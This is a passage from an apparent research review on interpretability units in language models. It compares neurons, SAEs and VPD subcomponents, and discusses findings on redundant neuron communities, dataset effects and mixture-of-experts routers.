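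Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they represented neurons by the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups of neurons without choosing the tasks first. For each of ten million prompts, they recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and split the resulting graph into communities.

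One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the predictions a lot, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept those six, plus four neurons that are nearly always active, and removed the other 86,006 neurons in the same layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

The six neurons are redundant. With the rest of those layers removed, taking away any one of the six made almost no difference, and the strongest neuron alone produced most of the effect. Someone who tested the neurons by removing them one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters. VPD's "any combination" condition is meant to prevent this mistake, and applying it here shows that the mechanism is the group. Even with neurons as the units, someone still has to find which ones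 belong together.

Such groups explain only part of what the model does. For 10.3% of new prompts, a community of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that accounted for twelve or more layers. Shilov and colleagues note that their method may have missed many groups, partly because it puts each neuron in just one community at each level of detail.

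Attention is a larger gap, because an attention head has no units with a nonlinearity of their own, so nothing in it corresponds to a neuron. One of the communities helps to copy a file name from earlier in the text and may work with induction heads, but Shilov and colleagues didn't test this. An account based on neurons can describe what happens at a token once the information has arrived, but it can't explain why the model attended to the place the information came from.

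### The texts that make neurons look clean

Descriptions of neurons depend on data, even though the neurons don't. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of neurons should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, since safety researchers worry about those. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a sensible minimum standard, that we should learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

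The router in a mixture-of-experts model has a similar effect. An expert's neurons only receive the tokens that the router sends them, so they may look specialised because the router has already sorted the text. inneratom-ai checked this in two models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The check didn't include Qwen3.6, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

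A neuron that responds to a secret password would be a separate unit even if the password never appeared in the data, an advantage over components that VPD has to learn. But the neuron's description would be wrong or blank, and nobody would know to look at it.

### Neurons and learned subcomponents

The clearest advantage of VPD's subcomponents over neurons is that they also cover attention. They also seem to give shorter descriptions. VPD's model needs about 205 subcomponents per token, including those for attention. If it needed 37.9% of its neurons, as the smallest Gemma 3 model does, that would be about 4,700 neurons for the MLPs alone. The comparison favors VPD, because using only those subcomponents raised the loss by 8.5% instead of 2.9%, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

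Neurons have the advantage over VPD in scale and stability. Researchers have studied neurons in models with tens of billions of parameters, while the main VPD results come from one small model. Two people studying the same network's neurons also start with exactly the same parts, whereas two VPD runs often find different ones. But the architecture determines what the neurons are, so this agreement isn't evidence that training organised the network's algorithm around them.

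Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison with transcoders would be more informative if repeated on VPD, which can spread each piece over many neurons. If most of the pieces that recur between runs involved one neuron each, then neurons, which take less compute to obtain, would be good enough units for much of the MLP. If the recurring pieces combined many neurons, and removing them had cleaner effects than removing the neurons, the original objection to neurons would have much better support.
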